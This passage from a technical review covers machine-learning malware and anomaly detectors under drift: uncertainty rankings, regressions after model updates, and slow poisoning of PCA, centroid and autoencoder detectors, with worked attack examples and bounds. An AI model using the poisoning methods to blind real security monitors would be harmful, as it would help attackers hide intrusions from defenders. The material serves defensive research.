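| Drebin, Transcendent (one part) | 31.5 | 5.24 | 0.66 → 0.63 | +6.0 | 9.9 |
| Drebin | 30.4 | 5.18 | 0.67 → 0.65 | −7.3 | 10.1 |
| MalCertain | 29.7 | 6.35 | 0.67 → 0.64 | −5.0 | 9.1 |
| SecSVM | 26.8 | 5.61 | 0.64 → 0.62 | −4.3 | 9.6 |

The loss of 0.81 to 1.61 points of F1 a month described in the previous section was consistent, with F1 falling in all 80 runs. Herzog and colleagues repeated the test on this dataset with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month. DRMD always had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin, with or without Transcendent, always had the lowest E-AURC, meaning it was best at ranking its own errors. Among the 1% of apps DRMD was most confident about, it misclassified 13%. This was higher than its error rate over all apps, so trusting only those verdicts would have increased the error rate.

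The typical error rate in this test was about 8%, at which a random ranking would have an E-AURC of about 7.8 on the table's scale. CADE's distance measure scored 8.20, so it was roughly as uninformative as a random ranking. The alternative area measure that Traub and colleagues proposed puts the 16 combinations in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91), but it shrinks DeepDrebin's lead over DRMD from 0.87 points to 0.26.

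Even with the better rankings, a team that checked each month's 400 most uncertain apps would have missed more than two thirds of that month's errors. Those apps contained between 17% and 31% of the errors, compared with 11.7% for 400 apps chosen at random, so confidence was still useful.

It is less clear how much a poor ranking harms retraining. Herzog and colleagues reprint the peer reviews of an earlier version, and one reviewer objects that finding current errors is different from finding useful training examples. A detector may learn a lot from an app it already classifies correctly, and little from an error that repeats many earlier ones. The study has no comparison with randomly chosen labels that could settle this.

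### Confidence measures also decline

Failure AUROC sloped downward over the 30 months for 13 of the 16 combinations, and for 12 of those it did so in all five seeds. HCC's pseudo-loss did worst and ended slightly worse than chance. HCC's softmax confidence, computed on the same predictions, held steady, so the decline in the pseudo-loss can't come from the detector making different errors.

That comparison doesn't fairly test HCC as Chen and colleagues designed it, because the benchmark trained HCC without the malware family labels that the original method uses, and used softmax confidence to choose which apps to label. In a separate test on older apps, with the original family-based training and 50 labels a month, the failure AUROC of the pseudo-loss rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

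The conformal method did not protect against the decline. All four Transcendent configurations lost ranking ability faster than the detectors they were added to. Conformal methods assume that the held-back apps are representative of the new ones, which becomes less true as apps drift.

### Why abstaining can lower F1

In Herzog and colleagues' test, F1 on the accepted apps fell for nine of the 16 combinations when the detector withheld its least certain verdicts, although one would expect it to rise.

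Withholding uncertain predictions can lower F1 even when a detector's confidence ranks its errors fairly well. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It catches 50, misses 50 and raises 20 false alarms, for 70 errors and an F1 of 0.59. It then withholds its predictions on 30 uncertain apps: 20 correct detections, five misses and five false alarms. A third of the withheld predictions are errors, nearly five times the overall rate. But the remaining predictions include 30 correct detections, 45 misses and 15 false alarms, so F1 falls to 0.50. Because F1 does not count correctly classified benign apps, losing 20 correct detections outweighs removing ten errors.

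Analysts can still review the withheld apps. If they label all 30 correctly, the detector and analysts together find 55 of the 100 malicious apps with 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.65. A negative figure in the table therefore doesn't show that the detector and analysts together perform worse. The figure does matter if apps stay in quarantine for days or if nobody has time to review them.

For HCC, too, the effect of withholding verdicts depended on the confidence measure. Using softmax confidence lowered its F1 by 13.3 points, while using pseudo-loss raised it by 4.1 points, even though pseudo-loss was worse at ranking errors overall. A measure that assigns high uncertainty only to apps the detector called benign can't cause correct malware detections to be withheld.

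### When the workload misses its quota

In Herzog and colleagues' test, the quota of 400 referrals averaged 11.7% of arrivals. CADE with softmax confidence referred 23.6%, or 993 apps a month, and in some months it accepted fewer than 20. This was partly because many apps had identical scores, so no threshold could select the right number. Even on the months used to set the threshold, the number of referrals missed its target by 49% on average.

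Thirteen combinations referred too few apps, and for 12 of them the shortfall grew. Falling arrivals could explain this without any drift in confidence. Monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 apps to 1,700, and a threshold set on busier months will produce too few referrals in a quieter one even if the distribution of scores stays the same. The results for HCC's pseudo-loss are harder to explain this way, because it referred more than its quota and the excess grew while arrivals were falling.

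How the owner sets the threshold also affects the results. One peer reviewer noticed that the earlier version's code set the threshold only once, although the paper described monthly updates. The October 2026 version recalculates the results with monthly updates and reports both methods. With a fixed threshold, HCC's pseudo-loss improved F1 on accepted apps by 14.6 points, but only by referring 1,159 apps a month. With monthly updates, it referred 570 apps a month and improved F1 by 4.1 points, so a gain from abstaining means little without the referral rate.

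### A rising F1 with a failing ranking

On Hypercube, F1 and the ranking of errors mostly fell together, so an owner who watched F1 would have known that something was wrong. Watching F1 would not have worked in one case on AndroZoo, a collection of older Android apps. Herzog and colleagues gave DeepDrebin 50 labels a month and evaluated it over 17 months, up to November 2021. Its F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which means that by the end a wrong verdict was slightly more likely than not to have higher confidence than a correct one.

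Both trends can come from the same process, although Herzog and colleagues don't identify the cause. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors a month, 80 with high uncertainty and 20 with high confidence. If retraining corrects 70 of the uncertain errors, 30 errors remain and F1 rises, but the share of errors made with high confidence grows from one fifth to two thirds.

Several results from the same dataset limit what one can conclude from this case. With 400 labels a month, DeepDrebin's failure AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. Drebin's stayed at 0.83 with only 50 labels. Over all 17 months, DeepDrebin's 50 most uncertain apps contained 14.3% of its errors, three times what a random choice would have found, so the top of its uncertainty ranking was still somewhat useful on average.

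F1 fell steadily on Hypercube, but not on every dataset. On APIGraph, a dataset of apps from 2012 to 2018, it changed by no more than 0.12 points a month for any of the four detectors, with or without Transcendent. On the dataset released with Transcendent, the monthly change ranged from −0.55 to +0.14 points, and on AndroZoo it was almost always positive. Abstaining also worked better on these three datasets, where it raised DeepDrebin's F1 on accepted apps whatever the number of labels.

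The APIGraph results also show why E-AURC shouldn't be compared between datasets. With 400 labels a month, CADE's softmax confidence had a lower (better) E-AURC on APIGraph, 3.81, than DeepDrebin's had on Hypercube, 4.53, but only because CADE made far fewer errors on the easier dataset. CADE's failure AUROC was about 0.32, far worse than chance, while DeepDrebin's never averaged below 0.65 in the two periods reported.

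All of these results come from Android apps, and nearly all the detectors used the same kind of yes-or-no features as Drebin. Network monitors or email filters might behave differently. AURORA also tests only natural drift. An attacker who deliberately made malware that detectors confidently classify as benign could produce a much worse ranking. The benchmark's monthly labels are available immediately and always correct, as in Kan and colleagues' retraining tests.

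### What an operator can track without labels

E-AURC, failure AUROC and F1 on accepted cases all require knowing which verdicts were wrong, including verdicts that no analyst checked. Researchers can look up antivirus labels years later, but an operator can't do that for last month's apps. Labels gathered for retraining don't solve this problem, because they mainly cover cases the detector was unsure about and so leave out the confident errors.

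Only the referral rate and its trend can be measured without labels. They are worth tracking because a sudden rise means that new cases are less familiar to the detector than before, and it adds to analysts' work. But a steady referral rate is weak evidence that the detector's confidence is still reliable. On Hypercube, the gap between DeepDrebin's referral rate and the quota stayed almost constant, with a trend of 0.01 points a month, while its failure AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

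To measure the ranking itself, an operator would have to label apps chosen at random rather than by confidence score. At an error rate of 8%, a random sample of 400 apps contains about 32 errors. That is enough to distinguish a failure AUROC of 0.65 from chance, but too few to detect a drop from 0.65 to 0.60. The operator would need to combine several months of samples to see a slow decline.

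## Does an update break protection that used to work?

Owners retrain a detector to stop its scores from declining, and they usually approve the new model if its average score is higher. But the new model can have a higher average and still miss threats the old one caught. For example, if the old model classifies 900 of 1,000 test files correctly and the new one classifies 920 of the same files correctly, the new model's 80 errors may include files the old model got right.

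| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The update corrected the old model's errors on 60 files (*positive flips*) but introduced errors on 40 files that the old model got right (*negative flips*). Accuracy rises by two points, yet 4% of the files regress. The two totals don't show this, because they are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 80.

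Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the *negative flip rate* for image classifiers:

NFR = (samples the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) / (all samples).

Two copies of one network, trained on the same images but from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other breaks about 5.2% of cases, even though the data hasn't changed. Even moving from AlexNet, an early image network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of 3%.

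Some researchers instead divide by the number of cases the old model got right. This measure, *backward compatibility*, is the share of those cases that the new model also gets right. In the example, it is 860 / 900, or 95.6%. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) credits the measure to Bansal and colleagues.

A flip rate may be low only because the new model makes few errors, since every negative flip is an error. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. In the example this is 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%, so the *relative* flip rate is 4% / 7.2%, or 56%.

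### Lost malware detections

When an update makes a detector miss malware it used to catch, no alarm is raised, so the error is probably harder to notice than a new false alarm, and attackers can exploit it. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which attackers bring back old malware that a detector no longer recognises because its updates used only recent samples. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few Android malware families stay dominant for years and that new variants of them keep appearing. Signatures, which match known files exactly, still stop the original files but miss slightly modified ones, so the learned detector has to catch those.

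An owner measures this loss by applying the formula only to malicious samples. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files are malicious and the old model caught 70 of them. The updated model misses ten of those 70 and catches five that the old model missed. The negative flip rate on malware is 10 / 100, or 10%, and recall falls from 70% to 65%. The other 30 negative flips and 55 positive flips are on benign files, so overall accuracy still rises from 90% to 92%.

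An update can also make a system flag benign files it used to clear, which matters because most files are benign. In one test by Ghiani and colleagues, the average update broke 3.17% of malware verdicts and 0.48% of benign ones. With the test's 10% share of malware, that means about 32 lost detections and 43 new false alarms per 10,000 apps.

Security vendors have known about this problem for years. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) discusses changes in predictions at FireEye, which used machine learning in its antivirus product. Mandiant's patent *Churn-aware machine learning for cybersecurity threat detection* describes how to train a new model so that its verdicts differ less from the previous model's.

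### Forgetting and backward transfer

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of performance on old data after a model trains on new data. It is a central problem in *continual learning*, which studies models that learn from successive batches of data without full retraining. Let A(k, j) be the accuracy on test data from batch j after the model has trained on batch k. Forgetting compares this with the best earlier accuracy on the same batch:

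F(k, j) = max A(o, j) − A(k, j), with the maximum over all earlier models o < k.

*Backward transfer* is the average change since the model first learned each batch. *Non-Forgetting Knowledge Allocation with Bi-level Competition for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for T batches:

BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [A(T, t) − A(t, t)], summed over t = 1, …, T − 1.

Suppose a detector's accuracy on the first batch falls from 95% to 92% after the third batch, and its accuracy on the second batch falls from 94% to 88%. Backward transfer is the average change, (−3 − 6) / 2 = −4.5 points. If accuracy on the first batch had risen to 97% before falling to 92%, forgetting for that batch would be 5 points instead of 3, but backward transfer would stay the same.

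In both formulas, gains on some samples can cancel losses on others. Ghiani and colleagues prove that when the previous model was the best so far, forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. For the 1,000 files, forgetting is 4% − 6% = −2%, so this measure shows no forgetting even though the updated model misclassifies 40 files that the previous model classified correctly.

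A detector can also score well on forgetting because it never learned much. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, tested methods for sorting Windows malware into 100 families, starting with 50 and adding five at a time. Learning without Forgetting, a method that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, had a forgetting score of 0.10. MalCL, which mixes synthetic copies of old malware into the training data, scored worse, at 0.15. But Learning without Forgetting had an average accuracy of only 10.7%, compared with 54.5% for MalCL and 88.5% for retraining on all the data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) also measures *intransigence*, the failure to learn new data, and considers a method usable only if both forgetting and intransigence are low.

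*ACORN-IDS* (2026) found a similar mismatch on five network-intrusion datasets. The paper's own method detected attacks better overall than Learning without Forgetting, although its average backward transfer was lower (−1.9 points versus +0.4).

How much a detector forgets also depends on the data. *ADAPT* (2025) took two Android detectors as they stood in the last month of a test and ran them on the first year's apps. On one dataset, both did worse than their earlier versions had, but on APIGraph the neural network did better.

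### Flips in continually trained Android detectors

Ghiani and colleagues measured flips on two datasets of Android apps. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 10% of them malware, and TESSERACT has apps from 2014 to 2018. They divided each dataset into three-month periods and used 80% of each period's apps for training and the rest for testing. They then updated a small neural network period by period, with five random seeds.

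One baseline updated the network on data from the new period only, and the other on all data so far. The comparison also included five continual-learning methods, which didn't reliably prevent flips. On ELSA, the average update with new data alone broke the verdicts on 3.17% of all malware in the test, or about 3.8% of the malware that the detector had been catching. Three of the five methods did slightly worse, at 3.38% to 3.46% of all malware, while Learning without Forgetting reduced the rate to 1.48%.

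The remedy they tested is *positive-congruent training*, which Yan and colleagues had proposed for images. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's outputs differ from the old model's:

penalty = λ × Σ [α + β × c(x)] × ½ ‖new(x) − old(x)‖²,

where c(x) is 1 if the old model classified sample x correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight α applies to every sample, β adds weight to those the old model got right, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Ghiani and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding the penalty to updates on new data only. The last three rows are for a larger network that reads an app's sequence of machine instructions, which they ran with three seeds.

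| Test apps | Update | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Negative flips on malware (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELSA, past and current | New data only | 84.0 | 84.5 | 3.17 |
| | New data with penalty | 83.7 | 86.5 | 1.05 |
| | All data | 87.1 | 87.8 | 1.16 |
| 2014–2018, past and current | New data only | 84.9 | 88.8 | 2.92 |
| | New data with penalty | 81.3 | 88.0 | 1.75 |
| | All data | 92.3 | 93.9 | 0.54 |
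| 2014–2018, current and future | New data only | 70.8 | 75.1 | 2.09 |
| | New data with penalty | 61.9 | 70.7 | 0.76 |
| | All data | 71.1 | 75.8 | 1.04 |
| ELSA, larger network | New data only | 76.3 | 79.2 | 7.08 |
| | New data with penalty | 63.9 | 74.3 | 3.35 |
| | All data | 85.2 | 85.4 | 2.91 |

On ELSA, the penalty cut malware flips by two thirds with almost no loss of recall, and F1 rose because there were fewer false alarms. It did even better in one test with a simple linear detector, where flips fell from 6.44% to 1.87% and F1 rose from 82.1% to 85.2%.

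The other results are less encouraging. With the larger network, the penalty prevented about 37 lost detections per 1,000 malicious apps at each update, but the detector missed 361 of every 1,000 instead of 237. On current and future apps from the 2014–2018 collection, recall fell by nine points. Part of the drop in flips may come from lower recall, because a detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose. The flip rates also vary a lot. For past and current apps in that collection, they were 2.92% ± 2.00 without the penalty and 1.75% ± 1.22 with it.

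Ghiani and colleagues also tested the harder task of naming malware families, adding ten new families at a time. With the penalty, one method's flip rate fell from 9.76% to 7.42% and its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. Training on all data was far better, with a flip rate of 1.52% and accuracy of 90.8%. The families were added in random order, so this test provides little evidence about how malware really changes over time.

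### What agreement with the old model costs

The penalty formula suggests why recall can fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it penalises the new model for disagreeing with the old one even where the old one was wrong, at two thirds of the weight used where the old one was right. If the old model classified a new kind of malware as benign, the penalty pushes the new model towards the same mistake. In Ghiani and colleagues' tests, F1 fell as α rose, while β made little difference except when α was small.

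Yan and colleagues found that setting α to zero, so that the new model copies the old one only where the old one was right, does little to reduce flips. When they trained the same image network twice without a penalty, the flip rate was 6.44%. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 lowered it only to 5.25%. Copying the old model everywhere, with extra weight on correct cases (α = 1, β = 5), lowered it to 2.35% and raised the error rate only slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. They argue that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all samples to avoid flips.

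The loss of accuracy was small in that test because both models were about equally good. It was larger when the old model was much weaker. In another of their tests, the new model had a larger network and more training data, and its error rate without the penalty was 23.8%, compared with about 35% for the old model. The penalty cut flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the new model's error rate to 27.9%.

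A simpler remedy is to average the weights of the two models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, did this for text classifiers, using

new weights = a × old weights + (1 − a) × retrained weights.

The weight a sets the old model's share of the average, so a = 1 gives the old model and a = 0 gives the retrained one. On a set of banking questions, an ordinary update raised accuracy from 82.8% to 86.2% with 3.0% negative flips. Averaging reduced negative flips to 0.8%, with accuracy at 85.5%. On news articles with a new category, averaging gave no improvement over an ordinary update. An owner can adjust a without retraining, but the model loses the benefit of the update if a is too large. Asadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off for Windows malware families, though they measured accuracy rather than flips.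 Accuracy was 51.1% with a weight of 0.1 on the newly trained model, 65.2% with 0.6, and 62.6% with 0.9.

Training on all data had the highest recall in every comparison in the table, and few flips, so it is generally a better choice than the penalty for an owner with the resources for it. Keeping a well-chosen part of the old data may be nearly as good. On Android apps, Rahman and colleagues trained on 50,000 samples instead of the 680,000 used in full retraining, and came within 0.4 percentage points of its average accuracy.

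Whatever the method, the owner can set a maximum flip rate as a condition for release. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that builds such a cap into training. Checking the cap requires a fairly large, fixed set of labelled malware that neither model was trained on. With 500 samples, a true rate of 3% gives about 15 flips, but the measured rate would typically fall anywhere between 1.5% and 4.5% by chance.

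Checking only the cases the old model was unsure about would miss some answers that flip after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six language model updates and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers flipped. No other signal predicted flips best in every case.

### Robustness negative flips

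An update can also weaken a detector against evasion without changing its verdict on the original file. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues call this a *robustness negative flip* in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). It occurs when an attack within a set limit can't make the old model misclassify a sample, but one within the same limit can fool the new model. The tester has to run the attack separately on each model, because a manipulation that fails against one may work against the other. The robustness flip rate is the fraction of all samples that flip this way.

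One study tested seven published image classifiers built to resist manipulation, using 2,000 small colour images and an attack that could change each pixel only slightly. Even when a more robust model replaced an older one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their resistance to the attack (the robustness flip rate). In one such upgrade, the attack's success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65% because 144 images became resistant while 126 lost their resistance.

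Their remedy, *robustness-congruent adversarial training*, starts from the new, more robust model and trains it further on manipulated images. The loss rewards correct answers and keeps the model close to its starting point. It also keeps the model close to the old one, but only on manipulated images that the old model classified correctly, so that the new model doesn't copy the old one's mistakes. They compared this method with ordinary positive-congruent training and with a version of positive-congruent training that also uses manipulated images. The comparison used the ten upgrades with the most robustness flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. The table shows average changes in percentage points, relative to simply installing the new model.

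| Method | Error on normal images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive-congruent training | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Positive-congruent training on manipulated images | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Positive-congruent training did by far the most damage to robustness, yet an owner who looked only at normal images would choose it. In the worst case, it cut ordinary flips from 3.27% to 1.12% while the attack's success rate rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. The penalty may not be the main cause, because this method also trained the model further on normal images alone, and the experiment did not test that extra training without the penalty.

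Robustness-congruent training avoided this damage, but it barely reduced robustness flips. The rate fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four images out of 2,000, and it rose in three of the ten upgrades. Angioni and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, training under a limit on flips approaches the best model that meets the limit. That model may still be less accurate than the best one without a limit.

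They expect the same problem in malware detection but tested only images. A malware test would need different limits on what an attacker can change, because the altered program still has to work. Ghiani and colleagues didn't measure robustness flips, so their penalty could have made the Android detectors easier to evade without the results showing it.

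## How much can slow poisoning shift a detector that keeps learning?

Of the detectors that keep learning, anomaly detectors are especially exposed to poisoning, because usually nobody labels the activity they learn from.

Suppose a detector watches how much data a server sends out and raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 20% above last week's daily average. The server normally sends 100 GB a day, so a thief who suddenly raised the total to 200 GB would set off the alarm. But if the thief increases the traffic by 10% a week, every day stays within the limit and the detector learns a higher average each week. After six weeks the average is 177 GB and the alarm limit is 213 GB, so a 200 GB day no longer sets off the alarm.

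Researchers call this *boiling frog* poisoning, after the fable of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats slowly. An owner can keep out crude poisoning by retraining only on data that raised no alarm, but none of the thief's traffic raised one. Four quantities describe how well a detector resists:

- **The attacker's share** of the new training data. In the example it reaches 44% in the sixth week (77 of 177 GB).
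- **The number of retraining rounds** the attacker needs, here six.
- **The shift of the learned boundary**, measured against the detector's own tolerance. The average moved by 77 GB, almost four times the original margin of 20 GB.
- **The missed-attack rate after each round**, measured on a fixed set of attacks. The detector would still catch the 200 GB theft after five rounds, when its limit is 193 GB, so a test at that point would find nothing wrong.

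### Experiments on a backbone network

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured the effect of slow poisoning on a detector, using traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The detector received the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements a week. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the joint variation in the data. The detector kept four patterns as its model of normal traffic and raised an alarm when a new measurement differed too much from them.

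The attacker wanted to hide a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. In the week before the attack, they added junk traffic from one compromised node. This made the volume on one route vary more, so the retrained detector accepted larger swings there as normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the attacks. In a single retraining round, adding an average of 4% more traffic to the route's links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% a week, the chance of evasion reached 50% after three weeks. If the increases compound, the route then carries about 16% more traffic than at the start, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary growth.

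An attacker who adjusted the junk traffic to the current traffic did better than one who added it at random. Giving the detector more than four patterns did not protect it. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) found that long campaigns needed much less junk traffic than short ones and only moderately more time. It also examined detection over the whole range of alarm thresholds and found that even small attacks could undermine the detector, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

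In *Antidote*, the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested three poisoning schemes against the PCA detector and developed a countermeasure. In 2008 they had proposed looking for one among robust versions of PCA. Robust statistics limits how far extreme values can pull an estimate. For example, the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and median of 12. If the last number becomes 94, the mean rises to 28 but the median stays at 12.

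Robust methods lose some precision on clean data because they also discount genuine extreme values. With bell-shaped data, the median needs about 57% more measurements than the mean to locate the centre equally precisely. An owner considering a robust detector should therefore also compare its misses and false alarms with the ordinary detector's on unpoisoned traffic. Slow poisoning may also get past a robust method more easily than a sudden burst does, because it avoids extreme values.

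### A limit on the shift

Experiments can show that an attack works, but they can't rule out a better one. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, therefore calculated the most an attacker could achieve against one simple detector. The detector represents each web request as a point, averages the training points to get a *centroid*, and raises an alarm for any point farther than a radius r from the centroid.

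The attacker knows the method and all the training data, and can add new points but can't change or delete existing ones. The detector learns only from points inside the radius, which limits how far each new point can move the centre. The *relative displacement* D is the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, divided by the radius r. An attack that lies 1.18 radii from the original centre escapes detection once D reaches 0.18.

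Suppose first that all the new data comes from the attacker. If the detector starts with n points and never discards any, then after i new points

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Nelson and Joseph had obtained a similar result in 2006. It is reassuring because each new point counts for less than the one before, but for the same reason the detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes. Most owners would want it to forget old data. With a window that always holds n points, the worst case is

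D = i/n.

The table shows how many points the attacker needs if n is 1,000.

| Displacement (radii) | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps the last 1,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the old training points helps a great deal against distant attacks but hardly at all against near ones, and the real web server attacks in Kloft and Laskov's data were near, at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Choosing which old point to discard doesn't help much either. When Kloft and Laskov replaced the stored point most similar to each new one, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned points. For 20 real attacks, the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35% of the 250 training points.

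The conclusion changes if the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the new points and the rest are honest. The average displacement after i new points, honest and poisoned together, is then

D = (1 − c) × ν/(1 − ν), where c = [1 − (1 − ν)/n]^i.

As i grows, c shrinks to zero and D approaches ν/(1 − ν), which it never exceeds, however long the attacker continues. In each step, poisoned points push the centre outwards by ν/n on average, and honest points pull it back by (1 − ν) × D/n. D is limited because the pull grows with D and cancels out the push when D = ν/(1 − ν).

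At ν = 0.05, the displacement limit is about 0.053. With a window of 1,000 points, the displacement is 0.032 after 1,000 new points and 0.052 after 5,000, so continuing the attack beyond that adds almost no displacement. Kloft and Laskov simulated half a million steps with a window of 100,000 points, and the results closely followed the formula.

The same formula gives the smallest share of the training data that an attacker needs to hide a particular attack, D/(1 + D). For 20 types of web attack, this share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of one case where the formula predicted 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

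These shares aren't comparable with the 10% in the Abilene experiments, which was an increase in traffic volume. The attacker's junk traffic could alter measurements throughout the week, so it may have affected far more than 10% of the training points.

### What breaks the guarantee

The limit depends on the attacker's share of the training data, which can be large on a site with little traffic. An attacker who sends 2,000 requests a day supplies 2% of the data on a site that receives 100,000 a day in total, but half the data on a site with only 2,000 honest requests a day. Supplying half the data allows a displacement of a full radius.

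Honest data must also keep entering the training set. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the radius, raise false alarms, and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false-positive rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the owner stops the updates and restores a safe version of the detector. The limit then becomes

D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

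| Attacker's share ν | Limit if all honest points enter training | Limit with a 0.5% cap on false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.182 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A tight cap barely weakens the guarantee. They judged the 0.5% in the table practical for a detector whose normal false-positive rate was 0.1%. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it.

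The assumption that honest data stays centred on the same point is a harder problem for the proof, since owners retrain precisely because that centre moves. If honest traffic drifts towards an attack, the attacker doesn't have to shift the detector as far, and the formula has no term for that drift.

The limit also applies to the average displacement, and the centre's actual position varies by chance around that average. With a 5% share and a window of 100 points, the variance formula gives a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.075 radii, which is more than the limit. With a window of 1,000 points, it is at most 0.024 radii. A small window lets the detector adapt quickly, but an attacker may be able to exploit moments when chance has moved the centre further than average.

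This proof covers one simple detector. Its results do not automatically apply to a neural network or a malware classifier, although the attacker's share is still a sensible thing to measure for both.

### Autoencoders in industrial plants

For a while, neural networks that monitor industrial plants looked much harder to poison. These detectors are often *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal sensor readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The attacker falsifies a sensor's readings, for instance by reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows.

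Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested such a detector on recordings from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and retrained the detector only on data that raised no alarm. Poisoning worked for some artificial signals but failed for all ten relevant attacks in the plant's data. They suggested that neural-network detectors for physical systems resist poisoning better than those for malware or images.

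Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) overturned that conclusion in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, where they repeated the test with seven of the ten attacks. All seven succeeded when the detector examined two readings at a time. Six succeeded when it examined 10, 20 or 30, even though the team had tightened the alarm threshold for three of the seven.

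Much of the reversal is probably due to how the team reproduced the attacks in the 2022 test. The plant's recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones, and attempts to reconstruct the true values were imprecise, so the team applied the same falsifications to recordings of normal operation. The team also trained the detector somewhat differently, so the cause isn't certain, but the earlier result is no longer good evidence that autoencoders are safe.

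They then tested poisoning on a simulated chemical plant, where controllers react to every false reading. These reactions made poisoning harder, because the poison could shut the plant down too early or disturb other sensors enough to raise an alarm. The attacker needed extra models to predict how the plant would respond, but all four attack scenarios still succeeded.

| Scenario | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoned sequences used |
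| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the plant shut down, too late to be of use.

With unlimited time, poisoning could hide almost any attack on the artificial signals. This fits Kloft and Laskov's analysis, although their formulas don't cover autoencoders. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its readings during the poisoning, so no genuine readings from that sensor counteract the shift.

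The attacker in these tests had complete knowledge of the detector, which is close to a worst case. When the defender used a different type of neural network from the one the attacker had prepared for, poisoning did not hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations. It still reduced the reconstruction error by a similar amount, so an attacker with more time might have succeeded.

Kravchik and colleagues also measured three defences:

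- **A stricter alarm threshold** increased the number of poisoned sequences an attacker needed, and made some attacks fail. On the water-plant data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **A longer input window** had a similar effect, but cost some accuracy. Average F1 over all the plant's attacks, without poisoning, fell from 0.846 with one reading to 0.824 with 40.
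- **Two detectors with different windows**, either of which can raise the alarm, forced the attacker to fool both. For one artificial attack, the attacker needed eight poisoned sequences against the short-window detector, five against the long-window one and 62 against the pair. For a smaller attack, the numbers were five, three and 12.

The pair of detectors looks promising, but poisoning still succeeded in both cases. The pair also needs testing on real plant data and may raise more false alarms than either detector alone.

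### Malware pipelines that label their own data

Malware classifiers learn from labels, so an attacker has to get a malicious file into the training data with the wrong label. This is possible because new malware arrives faster than people can check it. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new samples a day. Vendors process them with automated pipelines that collect files, label them and retrain the detector.

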